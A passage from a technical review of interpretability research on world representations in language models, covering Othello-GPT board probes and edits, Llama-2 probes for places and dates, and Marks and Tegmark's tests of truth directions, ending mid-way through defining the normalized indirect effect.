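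The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In the 8-layer model, Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and compared the resulting predictions with those for a real game that had the intended board. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although linear probes were close to their most accurate there. The model has probably finished using the board to predict moves by those layers, but the information remains in the residual stream. A researcher who edited only the layer with the best probe score could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the board.

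### Moves before the board

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account of how the model works: it first updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. To check this order, Nanda and colleagues read the board at each layer with their linear probes, and read the move predictions by applying the model's final output step early. They then compared the first layer at which the probes had all 64 squares right with the first layer at which all the top predicted moves were legal.

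For the first half of the game, the board was usually correct in an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct first, and this happened more often as the game went on. Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is strict, since even at 99.6% accuracy per square, more than one board in five would contain a mistake if errors were independent. But the pattern remained when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only those that make the legal moves legal.

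They suggest that the model has a shortcut for late positions. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so the model may only need to check whether an empty square has certain neighbors.

The board still matters in these positions. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They propose that the model contains several mechanisms for finding legal moves, or that early layers make a rough prediction and later ones use the board to refine it. An intervention can show that the model uses a feature, but it cannot rule out that the model also uses something else.

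The model is also less reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability the model gave to all illegal moves and averaged the total over 1,000 games. The average grew during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% error rate doesn't show this because it counts only the most probable move.

### How much of a world model this is

Hazineh and colleagues define a world model as information in a network's activations about the process that generated its data. Othello-GPT meets this definition, since its activations encode the board position and its predictions depend on that encoding. Many people expect more of a world model, such as consistent behavior on unfamiliar games and an advantage in learning new tasks about the same world.

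To test whether the result depends on this particular network, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, T5, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on the same games. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Training the models on ordinary text first gave no consistent benefit and often made the results worse.

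Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After mapping, the average cosine similarity on synthetic games was between 73% and 97%. This is weaker evidence for a shared board than the earlier probes, though Yuan and Søgaard regard it as stronger. They did not probe these activations for the state of the squares, and two models could have similar activations just because they had processed the same moves. The models they compared had also trained on only 20,000 games each, and on synthetic games 27% to 38% of their predictions were illegal. The study confirms that very different models can learn to predict legal moves, but it provides little evidence about how they represent the board.

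The training data may matter more than the type of network. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vafa and others that tested whether a model treats two move lists alike when they lead to the same board. The model trained on championship games often did not, and would predict a move after one list but not after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The model trained on random games did not have these problems, perhaps because random play produces much more varied positions.

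In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn from a small amount of new data. Their "inductive bias probe" retrains the whole model on a new task and examines how the model generalizes. Unlike a linear probe, it doesn't read activations.

Their main example is a transformer that was trained to predict the positions of planets and did so almost perfectly. If it had learned Newton's laws, a few examples of the forces on the planets should have been enough for it to predict the rest. Its force predictions were poor, and when Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a different wrong law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems.

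For Othello, Vafa and colleagues randomly labeled each board 0 or 1 and trained the model on 100 move lists, each paired with its board's label. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels. A board missing from the training examples has no correct answer, so they tested whether the model's answers depended on the board. Two lists that lead to the same board should always get the same answer, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. All the lists came from reorderings of the same ten opening moves, so a model could not pass by checking which moves a list contained.

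The study scored each property from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect) and compared a transformer already trained on Othello with one that started from random weights.

| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training on Othello made all five types of network that Vafa and colleagues tested worse at distinguishing different boards. It made every type except the transformer more consistent about identical boards.

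This is partly because the models tend to group boards by their legal moves. For the trained transformer, the second score was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also retrained a model to output the full board. It often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced frequently had exactly the right legal moves.

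These results don't contradict the interventions, which test how a model predicts the next move, as it was trained to do. Random labels for whole boards are a much stranger task. On more natural tasks in the same study, Othello training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at telling which color had more discs, and from 86% to 97% at comparing the number of black discs in the top and bottom halves of the board.

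One plausible explanation is that counting tasks need only the individual squares, which the model already stores in an accessible form, while random labels require it to tell complete boards apart. Its original training did little to encourage this, because two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction.

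## Maps and dates read from Llama-2

Researchers can easily look up a city's location, just as they can easily compute the state of an Othello board. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places, people and events through Llama-2 and tried to predict locations and dates from the activations. Their probes produced a recognizable map of the world. Later researchers have mostly investigated whether that map comes from the model, the probe's training labels or the way people use words.

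### Places, people, works and headlines

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets. Three contain places, one each for the world, the United States and New York City. The other three contain historical figures with their years of death (1000 BC to AD 2000); songs, films and books with their release dates (1950 to 2020); and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates (2010 to 2020).

To keep the probes from succeeding too easily, Gurnee and Tegmark put all the works of each artist or author into either the training data or the test data, never both, and did the same with New York buildings that belong to one complex. They also changed names like "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County", because otherwise the probe would have read the activation at the word "Iowa".

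They fitted a ridge regression probe at every layer, using the residual-stream activation at the last token of each name. The main score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. A probe that does worse than that gets a negative score. An R² of 0.911 leaves 8.9% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 30% of the standard deviation. At 0.359, it is about 80%.

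The table gives R² for probes at a layer 60% of the way through each model. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

| Dataset | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
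| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Larger models did better on every dataset. Pythia, another family of open models, did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens instead of two trillion. The New York dataset had the lowest scores, probably because many of its places are obscure.

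In Llama-2-70B, the nonlinear probe beat the linear one by at most 0.015, but this doesn't hold for every model. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) probed two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, for the coordinates of cities, and their nonlinear probes consistently beat the linear ones. They also pointed out that the usual squared error treats longitudes of 180° east and 180° west as opposite ends of the map, although they are the same line. Probes they trained to minimize distance on the globe produced a more realistic map.

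When Gurnee and Tegmark put a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a place's name, the probes' scores stayed about the same, which suggests that Llama-2 retrieves a place's location whenever it processes the name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably.

### A map made of country labels

The strongest objection to this result comes from Gurnee and Tegmark themselves: Llama-2 might store only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn the countries' locations from its labels. If the country directions are perpendicular to one another, a latitude probe could use the weights

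w = 46 · d(France) + 36 · d(Japan) − 14 · d(Brazil) + …

where each d is a country's direction, with length 1, and each number is the average latitude of that country's places in the training data. The probe would read 46 for Lyon, 46 for Marseille and 36 for Osaka. Together with a longitude probe of the same kind, it would draw a map of the world with every city at the center of its country.

A map that put every place at its country's average coordinates would also score very well. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) predicted the locations of almost the same test places from their true countries alone, using the average coordinates of each country's training examples. The R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the Llama-2 probes.

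To test whether the model stores more than country membership, Gurnee and Tegmark ran their probes on countries missing from the probes' training data. If the model stored only country membership, a probe trained without Brazilian places would put no weight on the Brazil direction, so it would put all Brazilian cities in about the same spot, regardless of where Brazil is.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" uses proximity error for this test because an error of 500 kilometers matters more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. Lyon's proximity error is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted location is. If 71 of 1,000 places were closer, the proximity error would be 0.071, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

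They fitted many probes, each with one country left out, and did the same for parts of the other datasets. These are the averages for Llama-2-70B:

| Dataset | Left out each time | Error when included | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | One country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | One state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | One borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | One century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
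| Songs, films, books | One decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | One year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

When the probes were tested on countries left out of their training data, the error for the world more than doubled but stayed far below chance. The probes generally placed a missing country in the right direction from the middle of the training data, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model stores its own layout of places and that the probe memorizes how to convert it to latitude and longitude.

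"Language Models Represent Space and Time" calls this evidence weak because the model could have features for the regions a place belongs to, at several levels. If one of these were a direction for South America, a probe could learn that direction's latitude from Peru, Argentina and Colombia, and would then put Brazil roughly where it belongs even if the model stored no coordinates. Similarly, the errors for dates may have barely risen because the model has features for periods that cross the boundaries between centuries.

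Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving whole continents out of the probes' training data. The probes on Llama-2-7B then had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than predicting the average location for every place. This result would be expected if the model stored only which region each place belongs to. But the test is very demanding, because a probe trained without the Americas has few training examples at far western longitudes.

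Another of Barenholtz's experiments counts against the simplest form of the objection. He removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country label, then fitted new probes. The overall R² fell to 0.01 or less, but within each country the new probes' predictions still correlated with the true latitude (0.55) and longitude (0.53). If the model stored only country membership, these correlations would be close to zero. Probes on the full activations reached only 0.35 and 0.23, presumably because they had to fit the much larger differences between countries.

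Llama-2 therefore stores more about a place than which country it is in. The R² of 0.864 for the United States also supports this, because all of those places are in one country. Neither result rules out features that represent which smaller area, such as a state, a place is in.

A latitude probe could also combine one direction for the latitude of cities with an unrelated one for the latitude of lakes. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by training the probe without one type of entity at a time and testing it on that type. In Llama-2-70B, the proximity error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the types mostly share their directions. For songs, films and books, it rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still ordered entities within the held-out type well, which suggests that most of the extra error came from placing the whole type too early or too late.

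### Maps from word statistics

Much simpler systems, such as the static word embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe, also produce maps. They give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it in a large collection of text. They don't process sentences, so any map in their vectors comes from word associations alone.

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard probed Word2Vec and five language models for the locations of 3,527 cities. They compared each probe with a control trained on shuffled coordinates. Linear probes had about 50% less error than the control on Word2Vec, and between 36% and 56% less on the language models. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometers. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed these poor results to the small size of the models, which had at most 345 million parameters. They didn't test word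 embeddings on their own data.

Barenholtz represented each world place and historical figure by the average of the vectors for the words in its name. He also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for every Wikipedia article and so can distinguish two places with the same name. All the scores below are for names that have an article vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
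|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Pythia on R² for places and come close to Llama-2 on years of death. But they have the advantage of being tied to the correct place or person, which a language model has to identify from the name, and of being trained on Wikipedia, the source of much of the data.

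The static vectors and Llama-2 differ more in median error. Llama-2's median error was 758 kilometers, a third of the article vectors' error. Barenholtz finds that most of Llama-2's advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations might also achieve. Llama-2 also located places more accurately within countries, but by a smaller margin.

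He also looked for the words whose vectors best track longitude. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and names of western places were closer to American universities such as Purdue. A probe can combine many such clues to estimate longitude, even though none of these words contains a coordinate.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that how often two dates or places appear together, compared with chance, depends only on the distance between them. For historical years, this association falls off roughly exponentially with the gap Δ:

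C(Δ) = exp(−|Δ| / σ),

where σ sets how quickly it fades. They proved that word embeddings trained on such statistics represent dates as a set of waves. The largest principal component varies slowly with the date, and later components oscillate faster and are smaller.

A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate a straight timeline. One slow wave can be nearly enough, since between −1 and 1 the best multiple of sin(πx/2) fits the line y = x with an R² of 0.986. Adding faster waves makes the fit more precise. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and similar ones in large language models. In both, the main components for the US states varied gradually across the map.

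These shapes can appear even if the text never mentions two of the dates together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two month names from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues argue that geography works similarly.

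Maps can also be decoded from static word embeddings, so decoding one from Llama-2 is not evidence that the model does more than compress word associations. Barenholtz recommends that researchers compare every probing result with static embeddings on the same items. He doesn't conclude that language models have no internal models of the world, and the results don't support that conclusion. People write about nearby places in similar ways, so the statistics of text reflect geography, and a system that compresses them well may end up with a map. "Surface statistics" and "world representation" are therefore not clear alternatives, and it is more useful to ask how the model uses the map.

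### Curved timelines

If dates are stored as waves, they should lie along a curve in activation space. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a curve for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, bending through several dimensions.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, developed a probe for curves of this kind. An ordinary probe predicts the date z itself, while this one also learns which function of the date, f(z), is easiest to predict from the activation x. It minimizes

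Σ (f(z) − w · x − b)²

plus penalties for large weights and for functions with sharp bends. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise f(z) = 0 would give a perfect and useless fit. The method then looks for the next-best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

Modell looked for the functions of time and location that a linear probe could best read from Llama-2-7B, using release dates and US places from the original datasets. The best function of time was almost exactly the date, so the ordinary probe had already found the main feature. Other functions of time were also readable, and after a rotation that made them easier to interpret, they distinguished between the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The functions of location distinguished between many US states, and the most readable one scored higher than latitude or longitude.

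This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture that a model stores positions as a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones. If so, regional features and coordinates are compatible explanations, because overlapping regional features can serve as a coordinate system. A curve could also explain the failure on missing continents, because a straight line fitted to one part of a curve can be far off on the rest.

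### Neurons for space and time

Even a very accurate map may have no effect on the model's output. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear probe recovers the locations of Manhattan's intersections with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for the same network with random weights. The paper does not show that the network uses these coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for signs that the model uses what the probes found. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. A neuron reads from the residual stream along the direction of its input weights and writes to it along the direction of its output weights. Activations projected onto the weights of the neurons they found correlated with the true locations or dates. For neuron L19.3610, in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, the correlation with the release dates of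 songs, films and books was 0.77.

These neurons partly answer the country-label objection. Their weights come entirely from training on text, without coordinate or date labels, so the probe's labels can't have created the pattern. Gurnee and Tegmark call the neurons "very strong evidence" that the model has learned these features and uses them. The correlation alone is weaker evidence of use, because a neuron could respond to something else that changes over time, such as the style of titles.

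They tested neuron L19.3610 by fixing its activation at a chosen value on every token, and repeated the run with many different values. The prompts had the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", so the next token should begin with the digit for the decade. Changing this one neuron's activation was enough to change the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tried. They ran the same test on nine other neurons in that layer for comparison.

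The experiment shows that the neuron can affect which decade the model outputs, but it used only three prompts and doesn't show that the model relies on the whole direction found by the probe. The neuron might also raise the probability of certain digits directly, without changing any internal estimate of the work's date.

Gurnee and Tegmark also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the points in Wikipedia articles where the model's predictions got worse. For one space neuron, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten worst cases. After "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its normal value. For the other space neuron, most of the worst cases were codes for types of climate. The two time neurons mattered most for the titles of songs and albums. These lists show where each neuron has its largest effects, but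 not how much it matters on average.

### Editing places and dates

Chen and colleagues tried to change how GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, represents a city's location. They gave it prompts such as "Paris is located in the country of" and edited the activation at the city's name with the gradient method that Li and colleagues had used on Othello boards. Taking 80 steps toward the true location raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while taking 80 steps away reduced it to nearly zero.

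They conclude that the model uses the location, and suggest that the improvement was small because the model was already near its best. The collapse is weak evidence, because so many steps in the wrong direction may have just damaged the activation. In a more specific test, Chen and colleagues edited Tokyo's location to match that of Buenos Aires, and trained a separate classifier to name the country from GPT-Neo's final layer. The edit raised the scores of South American countries and lowered those of Asian ones, but not by enough to change the answer. By contrast, edits to Othello boards nearly always produced the intended moves.

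Dates and other numbers are easier to change. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama-2-13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and looked for directions that predicted the model's answers, whether or not they were correct. Seven directions were enough to predict its answers about birth years with an R² of 0.91.

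They then added multiples of a single direction to the activations around the name, in five neighboring layers. The model normally gives Popper's birth year correctly as 1902. As they added more of one direction, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. When they subtracted it instead, the answer moved back to 1882 and 1880. A different direction best predicted the answers.

The rank correlation between the strength of the edit and Llama-2's answer averaged 0.84 for birth years across 100 people who were not in the training data. For longitude it was 0.55, so the evidence that the model uses a direction is weaker for location than for time.

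The edits also changed answers about other properties. For example, editing along the birth-year direction shifted the year of death the model gave, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this shift is expected, since people born later usually die later. But in the smaller Llama-2-7B, edits affected unrelated properties almost as much as the intended ones, with average correlations of 0.53 and 0.65. The difference was clearer in Llama-2-13B, at 0.58 and 0.85. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that Llama-2-7B may partly store a general scale from small to large numbers. If so, the model does use the direction, but the label "birth year" is too specific.

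Modell steered Llama-2-7B along the curved timeline instead of a straight direction. For each target year, he added the vector for that point on the curve to the activation at the end of a work's title, then measured how often the model gave a release date within two years of the target. He tested 1,400 songs, films and books. The edits worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and much less well after layer 15. From layer 20 on, they had no effect, although probes could still read the date there. Othello-GPT showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that attention heads have already copied the date from the title to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

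*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests whether a model uses a date to choose the tense of a verb, whereas the experiments above all require it to state a place or a number. In the open model OLMo-2-7B, a search for directions that affect tense found a single dimension at the last token of a year. Replacing its value with the value from a different year shifted the model's prediction between tenses. The edit worked from layer 4 to layer 22, and the same search found no such dimension in a network with random weights. The prompts state the year, so the model did not have to recall it from a name.

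## Marks and Tegmark's tests on true and false statements

A truth probe gives one number per statement, and many properties besides truth could produce the same numbers. For example, true statements about cities are also more probable as text than false ones, and more people believe them. Marks and Tegmark built their datasets to separate truth from some of these properties. They tested whether a direction found on one kind of statement would classify other kinds, and whether shifting Llama-2's activations along that direction would change how the model labels statements. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that Azaria and Mitchell's earlier truth probes did not generalize to statements containing the word "not".

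### Simple statements of fact

The study defines truth narrowly, as the truth or falsehood of a factual statement such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". This excludes correct answers to questions, because "What country is Paris in? France" is not a statement. It also excludes dishonest opinions ("I like that plan") and obedience to instructions. If a model is told to answer incorrectly and writes that Paris is in Egypt, it has obeyed, but the sentence is still false.

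Marks and Tegmark wanted to find out how a model represents facts it has learned, not how many it has learned, so they used fixed templates to write easy statements. They created the first eight datasets in the table and adapted the next three from earlier work.

| Dataset | Example | True? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Beijing is in China. | Yes | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in France. | No | 1,496 |
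| Spanish translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | No | 354 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | Yes | 354 |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | No | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | Fifty-two is smaller than ninety-one. | Yes | 1,980 |
| City conjunctions | It is the case both that … and that … | Half are | 1,500 |
| City disjunctions | It is the case either that … or that … | Half are | 1,500 |
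| Companies | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. | Yes | 1,200 |
| Common claims | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. | Yes | 4,450 |
| CounterFact | The official religion of Malacca sultanate is Christianity. | No | 31,960 |
| Likely | Ordinary text with a probable or improbable last token | – | 10,000 |

Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through the translations by hand and deleted words with several reasonable meanings. The number statements cover every ordered pair of different numbers from 51 to 99, except multiples of ten. Smaller numbers would have spoiled the pictures described below, because the first LLaMA model represents the difference between one and ten as much larger than the difference between fifty and sixty.

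Marks and Tegmark made each half of a conjunction true with a probability of 1/√2, or about 71%, so that both halves are true half of the time. If each half were true only half of the time, just a quarter of the conjunctions would be true. The halves were chosen independently, so a probe can't gain anything from a correlation between them. For the disjunctions, each half is true about 29% of the time.

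The adapted datasets are messier. They contain debatable cases, such as whether tomatoes are a vegetable, and the common claims include oddities such as "Rabbits can partially digest memories".

### True text and probable text

A language model's training rewards it for predicting text, so its activations probably contain information about how probable the text is. For the city statements, a probe could use this instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that Llama-2-70B gives it:

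| Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 |

Negation reverses the relationship between probability and truth because the model assigns a high probability to related words occurring together. After "The city of Paris is not in", it gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. A probe that reads probability would therefore do well on the plain statements and get most of the negated ones wrong.

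The "likely" dataset consists of text that LLaMA-13B generated, such as the start of a market report or a programming question, where the last token is either the one the model ranked most probable or the one it ranked hundredth. These texts differ in probability and mostly make no factual claim. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on them, but the probes were poor at telling true statements from false ones.

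Together, these checks make it unlikely that the truth probes detect only the probability of the text. They do less to rule out narrower properties, such as how closely two words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", and a model could represent that association separately from the probability of the whole sentence.

### Where the model holds the whole statement

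In the patching experiment that led Marks and Tegmark to the full stop, they copied activations from a run about Toronto into a run about Chicago. The prompt began with two labeled examples, a true statement about Tokyo and a false one about Hanoi. It ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and left the label for the model to fill in. For each copied activation, they recorded

log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE).

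A higher value means that the copied activation pushed the model further towards "TRUE".

Three groups of activations had a clear effect. Applying the model's final output step to the group at the end of the prompt gives tokens such as "true" and "TRUE", which confirms that these activations already contain the answer. The middle group, at the statement's last word and full stop, spans layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. An earlier version of the study found a similar group in layers 7 to 13 of the first-generation LLaMA-13B.

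Patching narrows the search from every activation in the prompt to about fourteen, but it doesn't show what they encode, because a copied activation carries everything that differs between the two runs. The Toronto sentence, for example, is true, but it also pairs a city with a country that often appears near it in text. Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that these activations encode whether the statement is true, and tested this with the methods that follow.

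### Pictures made without labels

To plot the activations, Marks and Tegmark gave the model each statement alone, with no examples and no question about whether it was true. They plotted the activation at the full stop along the two largest principal components. These components are computed without the truth labels, so a separation between true and false statements can't come from fitting the labels, as it might with a supervised probe that has thousands of weights.

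In Llama-2-13B and 70B, true and false statements from the curated datasets formed visibly separate groups. In Llama-2-7B, statements that compared numbers instead formed groups based on surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

The second component can also be informative. In an interactive guide to the pictures, which uses the first-generation LLaMA-13B, Marks and Tegmark show that statements of the form "x is larger than y" vary along one axis by truth and along another by the absolute difference between x and y. The first axis separates true statements from false ones even when x and y are close. If it measured how much larger x is than y, these close comparisons would sit near the boundary.

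The true and false statements in the adapted datasets don't separate along each dataset's own largest components. Marks and Tegmark explain that these statements are more varied, so they differ in more ways than truth. For instance, the company statements follow three templates, and their two largest components mostly show which template each statement uses. But when Marks and Tegmark plotted the adapted datasets along the components of the city statements, many of the true and false statements separated.

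Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a model might work out whether a statement is true, even without being asked, because this helps it predict text. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text can better predict the next fact. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this property. It memorized individual facts within a few training steps, and much later it began to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. The experiment shows one way a truth direction could arise, and their tests on pretrained models are consistent with it.

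### Opposed, perpendicular and aligned

If a model has a single truth direction, the direction from false to true should be the same for plain statements and their negations. In Llama-2-13B, the two directions for statements about cities were opposite in the early layers, roughly perpendicular in the middle layers, and aligned in later layers. Model size had a similar effect. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in Llama-2-13B and aligned in Llama-2-70B.

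Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents two features, truth and something like close association. A small calculation shows how these could produce all three pictures. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let c be 1 when the city and country belong together and −1 when they don't. Suppose the two features lie along perpendicular directions with strengths a and b, so that the activation is

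(a·t, b·c).

In plain statements, c always equals t, so the line from false to true runs along (a, b). In negated statements, c is the opposite of t, and the line runs along (a, −b). The cosine of the angle between the lines is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

| Strength of truth, a | Strength of association, b | Cosine | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Opposed |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Perpendicular |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | Nearly aligned |

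On this account, early layers represent mainly association, and truth becomes more prominent as the model processes the statement further. This order fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that, in the first-generation LLaMA-13B, true and false conjunctions of city statements separated four layers later than true and false single statements. Such a delay would be expected if the model has to evaluate the parts before the whole.

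Any feature that reverses under negation would produce these pictures, so they don't identify the second feature. The opposition also appears outside Llama. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted an axis to affirmative statements in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the axis ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards (AUROC 0.079).

The same calculation explains why training a probe on statements together with their opposites should help. With plain statements alone, the difference in means points along (a, b) and mixes the two features. When the data contain equal numbers of plain and negated statements, association is as common among true statements as among false ones, so it cancels out and the difference in means points along (a, 0).

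### Transfer to other statements

For the transfer tests, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on five collections: cities, cities with their negations, "larger than", "larger than" with "smaller than", and the likely dataset. They used logistic regression and mass-mean probes on all five. On the two paired collections, they also used contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels. They tested each probe on all the other datasets. For comparison, they asked the model directly, using a prompt with labeled examples, and trained a probe on each test dataset itself to see how well a linear probe could do there.

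Probes clearly transferred better in larger models. Marks explains how he and Tegmark interpret this in a comment on *how well do truth probes generalise*, a separate test posted on the forum LessWrong. A surface feature may be enough to sort one narrow set of statements, so a probe trained on a small model can be accurate on that set but fail on others. They think larger models also represent more abstract properties that different kinds of statement share.

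The type of probe mattered much less. Mass-mean probes transferred about as well as logistic regression. Marks and the LessWrong post both report that the covariance correction improved mass-mean probes on data like the training data but made them worse on other data.

Training on statements and their opposites improved transfer, as the calculation above predicts, but the gain depended on the test. Marks writes in the same discussion that, in the 13B model, adding negated statements helped mostly with other negated statements. It usually made transfer to plain statements slightly worse, and probes trained on cities alone did better on Spanish translations than probes trained on cities and their negations.

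A second feature would cause this. On plain statements, association is a useful clue to truth, so a probe along (a, b) benefits from both features. If the two are equally strong, its readings for true and false statements are √2 times as far apart as those of a probe that uses truth alone. A purer truth probe can therefore score lower on statements where association predicts truth. This makes average accuracy across mostly plain test sets a poor guide to which direction is closest to truth.

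Transfer also varied with the subject of the statements. In Llama-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark saw better transfer between datasets that rely on recalled facts, such as cities and translations, than between those datasets and number comparisons. Disjunctions of city statements transferred badly to and from almost every other dataset, and Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

*How well do truth probes generalise* covers a wider range of material. The author trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, using eight methods, ten layers and 18 datasets, five of which came from Marks and Tegmark. Among probes from the middle and later layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy achievable by training on the test dataset itself. The best, a difference-in-means probe, recovered about 92%.

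These percentages are easier to reach than they seem. If the best available accuracy on a yes-or-no dataset is 62.5%, a probe that guesses gets 50% right and so recovers 80% of that accuracy. The datasets also clustered by source paper, which suggests that the probes partly depend on how each paper worded its examples.

Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated some of the original transfer tests on Llama-2-13B in *MURANO*. The 24 accuracies they compared, for two types of probe, two training sets and six test sets, differed from the originals by up to 10.5 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two probes in the original study may not mean much.

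### The normalized indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the truth direction, which accurate transfer doesn't establish. Their prompts asked Llama-2 to label Spanish translations as true or false. A typical prompt gave labeled examples, such as "The Spanish word 'aire' means 'silver'. This statement is: FALSE", and ended with a new statement for the model to label. To make the model label false statements as true, they added the direction to the middle group of activations, at the new statement's last word and full stop. In the reverse test, they subtracted the direction from the activations for true statements.

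Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it once to the average activation for false statements would give the same probe score as the average activation for true statements. For a mass-mean probe, the scaled direction is the true average minus the false average.

The outcome measure starts from the difference between the probabilities of the two labels:

PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE).

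The normalized indirect effect (NIE) compares the change caused by the intervention with the normal gap between true and false statements:

NIE = (PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻).

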